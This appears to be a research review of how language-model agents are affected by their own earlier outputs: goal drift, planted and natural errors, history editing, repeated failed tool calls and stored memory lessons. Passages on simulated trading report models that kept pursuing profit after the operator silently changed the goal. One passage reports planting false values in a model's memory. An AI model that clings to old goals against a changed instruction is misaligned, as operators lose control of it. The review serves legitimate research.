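The takeover experiment changes the history and the world state together, and in the 30-step version every new model continued the same GPT-4o-mini run. A cleaner comparison would use the same drifted portfolio in two conditions, one with its full history and the other with a history that contains no drift. Any difference in behavior would then come from the history.

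Another of their experiments gives better evidence that the history itself matters. A model first pursued profit for 15 steps. Menon and colleagues then changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions, without announcing the change, and had the same model continue for 10 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. In one run, Sonnet put its whole new budget into the fastest-growing stocks, a choice that holdings left over from the first 15 steps cannot explain. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably, as did Sonnet with thinking on. In one run with thinking on, Sonnet wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate".

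The failures in this experiment look like over-reliance on the past, because the rewritten instruction was explicit and other models followed it. Still, the earlier actions were correct when the model took them, and only the rewritten instruction made them look wrong. A model could reasonably treat a conflict between its instructions and all its earlier actions as a sign that it has misunderstood something.

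Menon and colleagues also tested the models in a simulated emergency room. The agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and patient deaths pushed it to treat the sickest first. They measured drift as the share of patient pairs in the wrong order. When models took over from GPT-4o-mini under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. In the version where the goal changed, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully.

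Menon and colleagues suspect that the models recovered better because sorting a queue is simpler than trading stocks. Another possible reason is that patients leave the queue, whereas stocks remain until the agent sells them. The emergency-room results come from only five runs per condition, compared with ten for stock trading, but they show that a drifted history can affect the same model differently in different tasks.

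### Planted errors and a model's own

A planted error can be easier for a model to recognize than one it would make itself. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) changed one step in a model's written reasoning and had the model continue from there. The model corrected the error without being asked in 27% of cases. But the paper used only questions the model had previously answered correctly, so the model had shown that it could find the right step. An agent's natural mistakes are more likely to occur at steps it doesn't know how to get right.

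Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) compared artificial and natural errors directly in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They trained three small models to solve multiplication problems and 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, and inserted artificial errors into some of the training solutions. After each error, the models learned to write that they had made a mistake and then give the correct step. They then tested the models on new artificial errors and on errors that the same base models had made naturally after training only on correct solutions.

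On Sudoku, the Qwen model recognized 94% of the artificial errors but only 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, the Gemma model recognized 83% of the artificial errors and 20% of the natural ones. The two kinds of error looked alike. The program that generated the artificial errors could produce exactly the same wrong step for at least 95% of the natural multiplication errors that Wu and colleagues checked. They conclude that the context of the error matters. A random error often falls on a step the model could do correctly, while a natural one falls where the model's own calculation goes wrong. Even when the models noticed a natural error, they often wrote the same wrong step again.

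These were very small models trained on narrow tasks, but the mismatch could distort experiments that plant errors in either direction. If a model detects planted errors more easily than its own, it may correct them more often, and the experiment will understate how long the model's own errors last. But a model that detects many errors in its history may treat the history as the work of a careless writer and make more errors itself. Its own errors might not have this effect if it doesn't recognize them as errors. Researchers can avoid the mismatch by starting with a history in which the model itself made an error and replacing that error with the correct entry.

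## Experiments that remove or rewrite the model's earlier outputs

Researchers can also take a history the model produced, remove or replace the model's text in it, and test whether the model then does better. The errors in such a history are natural, so this avoids the mismatch between planted and natural errors. But the model's earlier replies also contain information it needs, and most edits remove that information along with the errors.

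### Conversations without the model's replies

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), Huang, Choshen and colleagues sampled 350 conversations of five to ten rounds from public logs of people using chatbots. Four models wrote a new reply at each round after the first, once from the full history and once from each of four shorter versions. One version kept all the user's messages but replaced every earlier reply with a placeholder. Another replaced each reply with a one-sentence summary. The third kept only the last exchange, and the fourth only the current message. GPT-5 then judged each reply written from a shorter version against the one written from the full history. One of the researchers checked 80 of these judgements and agreed with 74 of them on quality.

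The summaries and the last exchange alone each roughly matched the full history on quality for three of the four models. The user's messages without replies did so for one model, and the current message alone did so for none. The standard for a match was generous, since it allowed a gap of up to ten percentage points between the two confidence intervals.

Earlier replies often matter little because many messages don't depend on them. Huang and colleagues found that 36.4% of users' later messages stand alone, such as a new question about Python in the middle of a chat. Another 30.5% give specific feedback on a reply, and 33.1% refer back without giving details, as in "Reflect on your response". Removing the model's earlier replies did the most harm to these follow-ups. Responses written without the earlier replies won only about 40% of comparisons for Qwen3-4B and 30% for GPT-5.2. If a user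 complains that the second reference isn't working, the model needs the list of references.

These figures mostly measure how much a conversation needs its earlier replies, not whether models rely on them too much. In the main test, the replies in the history also came from the original logs, so other models had usually written them. When Huang and colleagues filled the history with each model's own replies, Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still did better with them, while GPT-OSS-20B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 did better without them. The DeepSeek result is fragile, because the full history scored slightly higher when the judge read only the final answers and not the reasoning.

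Some individual cases look like over-reliance. One user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for plotting complex data in two dimensions, and later asked for another method, t-SNE, instead. When the model could see its earlier code, it kept a distance setting from the UMAP version and introduced a bug. Without that code, it wrote the t-SNE version correctly. Huang and colleagues call this kind of carry-over "context pollution". An automatic annotator found it in 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 replies (14.3%).

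The researchers then took the 96 turns with the three most common kinds of pollution and replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. The annotator found no pollution in any of the model's new replies. They conclude that the content of the earlier replies, not the length of the history, causes the pollution. This result was almost guaranteed, though, because a model cannot carry over a reply that has been removed. The test also doesn't show that the new replies were better.

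Tasks with known answers give firmer evidence. In 2025, Laban and colleagues devised a test in which a simulated user reveals a task one piece at a time. Models do much worse this way than when they receive the whole task at once, partly because they guess at the missing details and then stick to their guesses. Huang and colleagues recovered part of the lost accuracy on 103 math problems of this kind by leaving out the model's earlier replies.

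### Finding the replies that do harm

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same method with five models and six kinds of task, including coding, database queries and function calls. They kept the user's messages exactly as recorded, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1.

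The five models scored about 0.19 lower on average when they received the task in pieces, so the gain of 0.027 from removing their replies recovered only about a seventh of the loss. The effect varied widely by task and model. Scores rose by 0.22 on function calls and fell by 0.13 on coding, where the earlier replies often contain a draft worth keeping. Four of the models improved, but DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.15.

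The replacement also shortened the history. To check whether this mattered, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. On 264 conversations, the long replacements raised scores by 0.068 and the short ones by 0.069, so the gain did not come from a shorter history.

They also replaced one reply at a time and had the model regenerate everything after it. They chose 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than when given the whole task at once, and made 1,440 edits, about six per conversation. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one edit raised the score. In the average conversation, 57.6% of the edits left the score unchanged, 31.5% raised it and 10.8% lowered it.

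The 63.7% overstates how often a single reply was to blame. All of these conversations had gone badly, and some of them had gone badly by chance. If a model solves a task half the time and researchers rerun only its failures, half of the reruns will succeed with no edit at all. Trying six edits then gives every conversation six chances to improve. Suppose an unedited rerun of a failed conversation has a 15% chance of doing better, and the reruns are independent. Six of them would produce at least one improvement in

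$$1 - 0.85^6 = 62\%$$

of the conversations. Li and colleagues did use the setting that makes a model always choose its most likely next token, but the outputs still varied. When they reran the edits with the largest effects in 60 conversations, only 43 gave the same kind of result (better, worse or unchanged) all three times.

Comparing each edited rerun with an unedited one removes this bias from the average effect. Li and colleagues did this for 40 of the failed conversations with Qwen3-14B, regenerating the same later replies in both versions. The edited reruns scored 0.085 higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.154. Of 219 edits, 57 led to a higher score than the unedited rerun, 35 to a lower score and 127 to the same score. Because both versions had the same chance to improve through regeneration, some of the original replies must have done harm. However,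 the comparison does not correct the 63.7%, and it covers only failed conversations, where harmful replies are most likely.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) reports a similar test on 111 passages from the assistant's replies in 30 conversations. The researchers reran the final turn repeatedly with and without each passage. Removing a passage raised accuracy by only 2 points on average. For 16 passages, removal changed accuracy by at least 25 points, up or down, but random variation alone would have produced about nine such cases. Most passages therefore seem to have little effect on accuracy, apart from a few that have a large one.

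### When the world still contains the error

In these conversations an error exists only as text, but an agent's error usually also changes something outside its history. An agent also needs the results of its earlier tool calls. *Agentic Context Management* tested three models on τ²-bench, a successor to *τ-bench*, in which a customer-service agent diagnoses faults with a phone service. With the full history, the models solved 68% to 79% of the tasks. When the harness removed all assistant turns, including the tool results, the models solved none and repeated the same lookups until they ran out of steps.

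*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studied narrower edits. Its first experiment used AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, using tools to find the right item for each empty square. The researchers took 319 runs that had stopped two thirds of the way through, after the agent had entered a wrong item, and restored each one exactly. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued every run from four versions of the history. The wrong item remained in the grid in all four.

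The table shows "recovery", the share of the next three squares needing work that held the correct item at the end. The square with the wrong item was among those three in 272 of the 319 runs.

| History | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Original | 50.1% |
| Original, plus a neutral note | 50.6% |
| Original, plus a truthful note about the error | 65.8% |
| Rewritten so that the agent seems to have entered the correct item | 43.7% |

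The truthful note identified the mistaken action, gave the correct item and pointed out that the wrong one was still in the plan. The neutral note was equally long but contained no information, so it controlled for the effect of adding a message. In the rewritten history, the agent's own call contained the correct item and the tool appeared to confirm it. If $T$, $N$, $F$ and $O$ are the recovery rates with the truthful note, the neutral note, the rewritten history and the original, the difference between the effects of the two edits is

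$$(T - N) - (F - O) = 15.2 - (-6.4) = 21.6 \text{ points}$$

The difference was positive for both models.

The truthful note and the rewritten history both contain the correct item, while the original history contains only the wrong one. Yet the models did worse with the rewritten history than with the original. If they merely copied items they could see, they should have done better. One explanation is that an agent treats its history as a list of finished work and does not return to a square that seems done. But that square accounts for only 2.3 of the 6.4 points lost. The rest came from other squares, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for it.

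The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of truthfulness, because the note also arrived as a user message, left the error visible and implied that work remained, while the rewritten entry did none of these. The note also included the correct answer. In a further experiment, a note with only the correct item raised recovery by 11.7 points over the original history. A note that identified the error without correcting it raised recovery by 1.6 points over a neutral note, which could be chance. These results give little reason to expect a 15-point gain from a harness that can detect an error but can't supply the correct answer.

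Another experiment on the same 319 runs is more directly relevant to self-conditioning. This time Pakhomov and colleagues corrected the plan in some runs. When the plan was still wrong, rewriting the history lowered recovery by 5.5 points. When the plan was right, so that the rewritten history matched it, rewriting made no clear difference (−1.6 points, interval −4.3 to 1.0). If the record of the error had been making the models worse, removing it should have helped here. The experiment involved only one error in a long history, so the result doesn't contradict the damage that Sinha and colleagues found when they planted many errors.

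### A message that is true in one world and false in the other

The second experiment changed the agent's history and the database independently. It used AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps in which an agent writes code to carry out requests. Pakhomov and colleagues stopped 65 runs just after the agent had successfully changed a database, for example by saving a draft email. They then either kept the original message confirming the change or replaced it with one reporting that the operation had failed and no data had changed. They also restored the database to its state just before or just after the change, so each message was true in one state and false in the other. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 went on to complete the whole task, over 1,040 runs.

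| Message in the history | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28.5% | 48.8% |
| Failure | 45.4% | 38.5% |

The success message lowered the completion rate by 16.9 points when the change was missing and raised it by 10.4 points when it was present. The interaction is the difference between these two effects:

$$10.4 - (-16.9) = 27.3 \text{ points}$$

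Its 97.5% confidence interval runs from 14 to 42 points. Pakhomov and colleagues later tested six more models. Of all eight models, six showed a clearly positive interaction at 97.5% confidence and seven did at 95%. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, which often repeated the request regardless of the message.

After a success message, the models sent the same request again in 53% of runs when the change was missing from the database and in 10% when it was present, so they must often have noticed the database's state and not relied on the message alone. A false failure message could make them do the work twice. When the original step had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added an identical row in 51% of runs after a false failure message and in 4% after a true success message.

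The wording of the messages may explain part of the interaction. Only the failure message mentioned that no data had changed, and a success message sometimes included a detail such as the number of the new draft. An agent that used this number when no draft existed could fail at a later step even if it had ignored the word "success". The false messages also looked like tool results, so a model that accepted them was not necessarily relying on its own words.

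An error can affect an agent's next action both through the history and through changes to the environment. Deleting the record of the error may remove a misleading example, but it leaves the damage in place and removes the agent's best clue to the cause. If the deletion brings no improvement, the recorded error may still have been harmful, since losing the clue may have cancelled out the benefit of removing the example. A harness can avoid this conflict by rewinding the files and the history together, but some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

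Such conflicts also arise without editing. The agent declared that it had finished in 1,074 of the original AgentCE-Bench runs, and in 393 of these the plan contained a wrong item that a tool had confirmed as entered. The AppWorld conflicts were artificial, because every successful change in the original runs had really taken effect.

### Choosing what to keep

A sliding window suits few tasks as well as it suited the running sum, so a harness needs a way to select which parts of the history to keep. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict, for each user message, whether to include the model's earlier replies in the context. Using the classifier preserved over 99% of the full history's performance with 87% of the text. But it was weak at predicting whether the judge would prefer the response written with the earlier replies or the one written without them, and no single feature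 of the conversation reliably predicted that preference.

*Agentic Context Management* instead uses a second model as a reviewer. The reviewer reads only the user's messages and describes what the user wants. It then compares the assistant's replies with this description. If it finds a problem, the harness replaces the conversation with the description and the work the reviewer considers correct. This raised accuracy from 56% to 76% on the full set of 107 database problems in Laban and colleagues' format. Removing every assistant reply gave 69%.

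A model that summarized the history faithfully achieved only 53%. It did not point out an assistant error in any of 340 summaries, so the mistaken assumptions stayed in them. Summaries had worked well in Huang and colleagues' ordinary chats, but many messages there did not depend on the earlier replies.

The assistant's replies easily misled the reviewer. When the researchers let it read them while it was working out what the user wanted, accuracy fell from 80% to 40% on math, from 53% to 11% on coding and from 32% to 8% on database queries. With no reviewer, accuracy was 60%, 16% and 4%. These are single runs on tasks chosen for their difficulty, but the drops are large, and telling the reviewer to ignore the replies did not solve the problem. A model can evidently rely too much on an earlier answer even when its job is to check it.

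The harness discards nearly all of the assistant's text and rebuilds the task from the user's messages, so the method is not really selective. Rebuilding the task this way works only when the user's messages contain all of it. On τ²-bench, where much of the necessary information comes from tools, no version of the method outperformed keeping the full history.

Removing old attempts can also change what a model does without making it succeed. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) studied models that revised a text to reach an exact length and kept returning to versions they had already tried. Removing the earlier drafts and feedback made Llama 3.1 8B 42 percentage points more likely to write something new at the next step, and GLM-4 9B 49 points more likely, but it improved final success much less reliably. On other tasks, removing this history sometimes made the repetition much worse.

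The record of a failed attempt can stop being useful partway through a run. For example, an agent needs the record of a failed file search until it finds the file, but may not need it afterwards. *When to Forget* (2026) presents a harness that estimates whether the rest of the run still depends on a recorded failure. The researchers first test possible rules for editing the history on separate tasks, and accept a rule only if it keeps the measured risks within limits set in advance.

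### Lessons from past runs

Many harnesses also carry text from one run into the next. After a task, the model writes a lesson or summary, and the harness shows it to the agent when a similar task comes up. The agent's earlier output can then influence a run whose history is otherwise empty.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle they call error reproduction. Suppose an agent wrongly concludes that a shop's search tool accepts only two words. In later runs it searches with two words, and some of those runs succeed. When the model writes new lessons from the records of these runs, it may again conclude that short searches work best. Deleting the first lesson won't remove the error, because the runs that lesson influenced are still in memory.

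One study compared several kinds of memory across three models and three benchmarks, including ALFWorld and WebShop. After ten rounds of practice, agents that stored only the raw records of past runs succeeded on 53.5% of new tasks. Agents that stored only lessons succeeded on 49.0%, and those that stored both succeeded on 49.3%. The most successful agents, at 59.9%, stored the raw records, wrote new guidance for each task when that seemed useful, and then discarded it.

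That design also learned when to write guidance, so discarding the guidance explains only part of its lead. A closer comparison used the same kind of guidance but either saved or discarded it after the task. Discarding it gave better results in all four settings, by 3 to 28 points. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that as a model kept rewriting its memory, the memory helped at first but then became less useful, sometimes ending up worse than no memory. Agents that simply kept the raw records remained competitive.

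This is good evidence that stored lessons can do harm, but weaker evidence for the cycle. Wang and colleagues labelled a lesson harmful if runs that used it succeeded less often than runs that did not. In most settings, lessons were more likely to be labelled harmful if they came from runs that had used other harmful lessons. Hard tasks could produce the same pattern by lowering the success rate of every lesson connected with them, which is another case of unobserved heterogeneity. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only an association.

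They also gave an agent lessons that another model had written to be correct or wrong, and tested it on 30 AppWorld tasks. The agent succeeded on 40% of the tasks with correct lessons, 20% with wrong ones and 23% with none. Wrong lessons lowered the total by only one task compared with no lessons, so most of the difference between correct and wrong lessons comes from the correct ones helping.

*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that many lessons written after a single run helped with similar tasks but did harm on tasks just outside the range where they applied. Broad, vague lessons did the most damage. In a *MemDoctor* (2026) experiment, researchers planted false values in the memory of a model that answered questions about long conversations. The false values raised its failure rate by 43 points, and 80% of them were still in memory at the end. The harm depended on whether the model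 had other evidence for the same fact.

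## Why agents repeat a call that has just failed

Suppose an office agent has to list the appointments for one day. It calls `list_events(date='September 19, 2026')`, and the tool returns an error because it accepts only dates written like 2026-09-19. The harness adds the call and the error message to the history, which is supposed to lead the model to write something different. Gumaan tested this assumption on small models and found that the record made them more likely to repeat the call.

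### Separating the call from the error message

Let $p_{\text{before}}$ be the probability that the model writes a certain faulty call when that call is not yet in its history, and $p_{\text{error}}$ the probability once the history includes the call and its error message. Gumaan defines the corrective gain as the fall in log-probability from the first to the second:

$$G = \ln p_{\text{before}} - \ln p_{\text{error}}$$

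A positive gain means that the record discourages repetition, as the harness designer intended, and a negative gain means that it encourages repetition.

To separate the effect of the call's text from that of the error, Gumaan also measured the probability with a neutral acknowledgement in place of the error. This third probability, $p_{\text{neutral}}$, splits the change into a copying part and a meaning part:

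$$\Delta_{\text{copy}} = \ln p_{\text{neutral}} - \ln p_{\text{before}}$$

$$\Delta_{\text{meaning}} = \ln p_{\text{error}} - \ln p_{\text{neutral}}$$

The two parts add up to $-G$. If error messages work as intended, the meaning part should be negative and large enough to outweigh the copying part.

Gumaan tested six instruction-tuned models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, in a simulated office with twelve tools. Each failed call was a correct call with one fault deliberately added, such as a missing argument or a wrongly formatted date, so every model faced identical failures. Three of the models also repaired short Python programs, where the error messages came from the Python interpreter.

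On the tool calls, the gain was negative for all six models and averaged −17.38 in natural logarithms. A call contains many tokens, and the record multiplied each token's probability by about 2.8 on average. The per-token figure was about the same for program repair. Gumaan also compared the failed call with the correct call and two other wrong calls. The failed call's share of the four calls' combined probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

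When the models always chose their most likely next token, they reproduced the failed call exactly on an average of 19% of items, compared with 0% before the attempt. The rate differed greatly between model families. It was 27% to 43% for the three SmolLM2 models, 3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, and zero for Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B.

Copying accounted for 83% of the effect on tool calls. The error message accounted for the rest by making repetition slightly more likely, perhaps because it named the tool and the faulty argument again. In program repair, the message made repetition slightly less likely, but the effect of copying was typically about 61 times larger.

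These figures may not apply to a model's own mistakes. The models would rarely have chosen the planted calls, so the probabilities started very low and had a lot of room to rise. A model may already have given its own mistaken call a probability of 40%, for example. The log-probability can then rise by at most $-\ln 0.4 = 0.92$, but an error message could still lower it a great deal. The balance between copying and meaning could therefore be quite different.

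### Copying heads

The repetition probably comes from induction heads, a kind of attention head. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer, the type of network behind these models, that let it use earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. Induction heads, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues described in 2022, match the latest tokens to an earlier occurrence and make whatever followed them there more likely to come next. This basic operation does not depend on whether the earlier call worked, so once the model has written `list_events(date='`, an induction head can match those tokens to the failed call and raise the probability of "September".

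This kind of copying would also explain why the correct call became more likely after the failure, since the correct call shares most of its tokens with the failed one, but the likelihood of the failed call rose much more. Gumaan measured only the models' outputs, so the role of these heads is an inference. Other heads are known to suppress copying, and they may be stronger in some models than in others.

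Further tests on two of the models suggest that the text of the call affects repetition more than the wording of the error does. A longer error message that named the correct argument made no measurable difference. When the same call failed twice, the log-probability of writing it again rose by a further 3.3. A note that an attempt had failed, without the call or an explanation, reduced repetition at least as much as a note describing the error.

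However, both notes left out the call's arguments as well as its exact wording. A plain-English note that the agent had asked for "the nineteenth of September" would test whether the model copies the exact string or sticks to its earlier choice, as it would under an auto-suggestive delusion.

### Four remedies

Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B choose its own actions on 24 tasks, with up to six steps each and no random sampling. In the table, "exact repeats" is the share of failed actions that were identical to an earlier failed action in the same run. A run counted as ending in a loop if it used all its steps and repeated an action.

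| What the harness did after a failure | Exact repeats | Runs ending in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Also told the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Replaced the call with a description of the failure | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Kept the call but blocked the exact string | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Used the description and the block | 7% | 4% | 33% |
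| Deleted the failed attempt | 80% | 67% | 33% |

The description was based on the harness's own error codes. It might give the reason a call to `find_contact` failed, such as an argument name the tool did not recognize. In the probability tests on tool calls, using the description removed 76% of the increase that the ordinary record caused. Repeats also fell during the runs, but with so few tasks, the drop could be chance. A description can leave out the detail that the model needs to correct, such as a misspelled name.

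To block a string, the harness lets the model write all of it except the last token, whose probability it sets to zero. Blocking the first token would also rule out the corrected call, which often begins the same way. The block clearly reduced exact repeats, but on one task the model kept the faulty call and added pieces of the error message to it as an extra argument. Each version counted as a new action, although it still contained the original mistake.

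Neither the description nor the block increased the number of tasks solved. This is partly because in 18% of its actions this model wrote ordinary prose when the harness required a call, and changing the record of failures would not fix that.

Gumaan concludes that telling the model not to repeat itself does not remedy repetition, because the instruction barely changed the probability of the failed call. The runs are less conclusive, since the confidence interval for the change in exact repeats extends from a fall of 44 percentage points to a rise of 12. The instruction was also the only remedy that clearly raised the success rate, by 17 points (interval 4 to 33), though the experiment does not show why.

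### Why deletion produced the most repetition

Deleting the failed attempt gives the model exactly the same input it had before the failure, so a model that always chooses its most likely next token will write the same call again. If the second call in a six-step run fails and the model repeats it until the end, four of its five failures are repeats, or 80%. The result in the table is therefore about as high as it could be, and it reflects the setup more than this model in particular.

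An agent that samples gets a new draw on each retry. If it had a 60% chance of writing the faulty call, it has the same 60% chance on each retry after deletion, and a $1 - 0.6^3 = 78\%$ chance of writing something else at least once in three retries. Deletion also makes the corrective gain zero by definition, so whenever an ordinary record has a negative gain, an agent that samples should repeat itself less with deletion than with the record. Gumaan's probability measurements therefore support deletion for such agents, at least after failures like the planted ones. Gumaan accepts that the 80% result is specific to agents that do not sample.

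Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, had recommended deletion on the basis of a simple model. An attempt is a chain of $T$ tool calls, all of which must succeed. Each call fails with probability $\varepsilon_0$ on the first attempt and with a higher probability, $\varepsilon_1$, on later attempts, because the history then contains a failure. With $p_i = (1-\varepsilon_i)^T$, the chance of success within $K$ attempts is

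$$p_0 + (1-p_0)\left[1-(1-p_1)^{K-1}\right]$$

Yang fitted this to the published results of a coding agent that solved 76.1% of a set of real software problems in one attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts had been independent, with the same chance of success on every problem, the agent would have solved 98.6% within three. Assuming eight calls per attempt, Yang estimates that an earlier failure multiplies the error rate per call by 7.1.

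Differences in difficulty can explain the same two scores even if the history does no harm. Suppose the agent can never solve 18.8% of the problems and has a 93.7% chance of solving each of the others on every attempt. It will then solve 76.1% in one attempt and 81.2% within three. Yang reports that agents that started afresh each time also solved far fewer problems than they would have if their attempts were independent, and attributes this to task difficulty. One solved 49.5% of its problems within five attempts, compared with a predicted 86.7%.

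### Repeated calls by larger models

Much larger models also repeat calls. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that answered questions by searching databases or Wikipedia. Under step-by-step planning, the agent chose each call after reading the result of the previous one. The table shows the share of questions on which it repeated at least one call with identical arguments. GrailQA and GraphQ use a database, and the HotpotQA tasks combine up to five questions about Wikipedia.

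| Model | GrailQA | GraphQ | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 29.3% | 35.8% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.0% | 3.1% | 39.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.1% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.2% | 1.1% | 0.4% |

When Gemini-3-Flash instead wrote a complete plan and revised it only after a failure, its rates fell to 1.9%, 0.0% and 5.9%. It also answered more questions correctly, for example 84.5% instead of 69.1% on GrailQA. But the message requesting a revised plan included an instruction not to repeat any step already carried out, which the published step-by-step prompts lacked. That instruction may explain some of the difference.

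Sampling temperature may matter too. Otani and colleagues ran Gemini-3-Flash at temperature 0, which makes a model almost always choose its most likely next token. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends a temperature of 1.0 for these models and warns that lower values may cause looping. Low temperature cannot be the whole explanation, since GPT-5-mini repeated calls on 39.5% of the HotpotQA tasks at temperature 1, while GPT-4.1-mini rarely repeated any at temperature 0.

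In one HotpotQA example, Gemini-3-Flash searched for the occupations of the film director John Schlesinger, but the search tool found only a Richard Schlesinger. The model reworded its query twice, then sent one identical to an earlier query. It may have copied the earlier query, or it may have had no better one left to try.

### What a repeat count leaves out

Repeating a call can be the right choice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) simulates faults such as timeouts and partly completed writes. If a call to send a message times out, the agent cannot tell from the error whether the message was sent. The proposed harness therefore checks whether the action took effect and repeats the call only if it did not. An agent also has good reason to rerun the same tests after it edits the code. Otani and colleagues counted repeats whether or not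 the original call had failed, so their figures may include some useful ones.

A stricter definition of repetition leaves out more of the sensible retries but still doesn't show why agents repeat calls. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts a repetition only when an agent makes the same call with the same arguments on at least three consecutive turns. This happened in 12.4% of samples for one unnamed model and 28.9% for another. The model with the higher rate also got stuck on the same idea in 55.3% of samples, so it may have reached the same call by the same reasoning each time, and blocking the exact text of the call would not change that reasoning.

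Loops often accompany failure, but a hard task can cause both. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) offers better evidence because it randomly falsified some of what an agent observed while trying to open a mechanical lockbox. With these false observations, the agent looped less and succeeded up to 2.85 times as often. False observations shouldn't help an agent understand the lockbox, but they change what it reads from one step to the next, which may be enough to break a loop.

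### How far the results carry to large models

Within the SmolLM2 family, the corrective gain on tool calls weakened from −23.9 in the smallest model to −13.9 in the largest. Nearly all of the change came from less copying, while the part due to meaning stayed about the same. A line fitted through all six models reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan rejects this extrapolation as a prediction.

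Other studies suggest that the strongest models loop less, though larger models do not always do so. *TIDE* (2026) counts a loop when an agent returns to an earlier state and then repeats the same sequence of actions. Across five environments, loops made up at most 0.2% of actions for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In FrozenLake, a grid-crossing game, they made up 37.7% for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 32.0% for a 4-billion-parameter one. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found no significant correlation between a model's size and repetition in its written reasoning.

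Strong models also recover from some of their loops. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), where agents follow links from one Wikipedia page to another, Gemini 3 Pro looped in 13% of easy tasks but recovered in 62% of those cases. On the hardest tasks, its recovery rate fell to 10%, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate at 12%.

The text-revision experiments in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* included newer models. After each failed draft, a program told the model exactly what was still wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol met all the requirements within eight revisions in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, so they must rarely have stayed stuck on a failed draft. Success among the other 17 models ranged from 17.4% to 92.8%, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did slightly better than the 70-billion-parameter one. Revising a draft is different from making a tool call, but these results make it unlikely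 that recorded failures cause every large model to get stuck.

No one seems to have published a repeat of Gumaan's measurement on larger models. It takes only a few hundred scoring passes per model, and where token probabilities are unavailable, researchers could sample the next call many times instead. They could start from calls the model itself got wrong, then compare how often it repeats them after the real error, after a neutral message and after deletion.

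## Whether it matters that the earlier words are the model's own

An agent's earlier text might change its behavior because the text is its own, or simply because a language model responds to whatever it reads. Some evidence favors the second explanation, since models that took over a run in which another model had drifted often kept drifting, although they had written none of the earlier text. If ownership does matter, a harness designer could perhaps get an agent to question an old claim just by presenting it as someone else's; otherwise, a wrong claim will mislead the agent however it is labeled.

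Whether text is the model's "own" can refer to its role label, its stated author or its actual author, which always agree in an ordinary run. The role label marks the part of the input where the text appears, such as the assistant's turn or a user message. The stated author is whoever the prompt names as the source. The actual author is whoever generated the text. Experiments can vary them separately, for example by inserting a wrong sum that the model did not write into the assistant's turn.

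### Moving a claim to another role

*The Self-Correction Illusion* inserted a wrong intermediate result, such as 5 × 16 = 96, among a model's own thoughts. The researchers kept only the problems on which the model then continued for two turns without correcting it, and asked the model to audit its reasoning. In one condition they added nothing before asking. In the others they first repeated the claim verbatim in a user message, a calculator's result or a system message tagged as memory. They tested nine models on arithmetic and logic puzzles, in 12 settings of 30 problems each.

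In 10 of the 12 settings, at least one external label significantly raised the share of replies that named and rejected the claim. The best label in each of those settings added 23 to 93 percentage points. Nine of the 10 results remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

Some labels worked better than others. Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the arithmetic claim when it appeared only as a thought. The rejection rate rose to 60% with a plain user message and 87% with the memory, but only to 3% with the calculator's result. If it were enough for the claim to come from a source other than the model, the calculator's result should have worked too.

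The external labels also came with a second copy of the claim, placed just before the audit request. A model might notice the claim more easily for that reason alone. The researchers checked this with one model, Qwen2.5-72B, on arithmetic:

| How the claim appeared | Replies that named and rejected it |
|---|---|
| In a thought only | 16.7% |
| Again, in a second thought | 23.3% |
| Again, in brackets, after "NOTE:" or in tags with no role | 33.3% to 40.0% |
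| Again, in a system message with a nonsense tag | 30.0% |
| Again, in a system message tagged as memory | 70.0% |

A second copy under the same label added only 6.7 points, which could be chance, so repetition cannot explain most of the effect. Setting the claim apart from the surrounding text seems to help somewhat. But the system message with a nonsense tag did no better than brackets, so the role alone had little effect here. Most of the remaining gain depended on the word "memory" or a similar one, since "retrieved" reached 63.3%. These results suggest that a model responds to what a label means, not just to whether the text has its own label.

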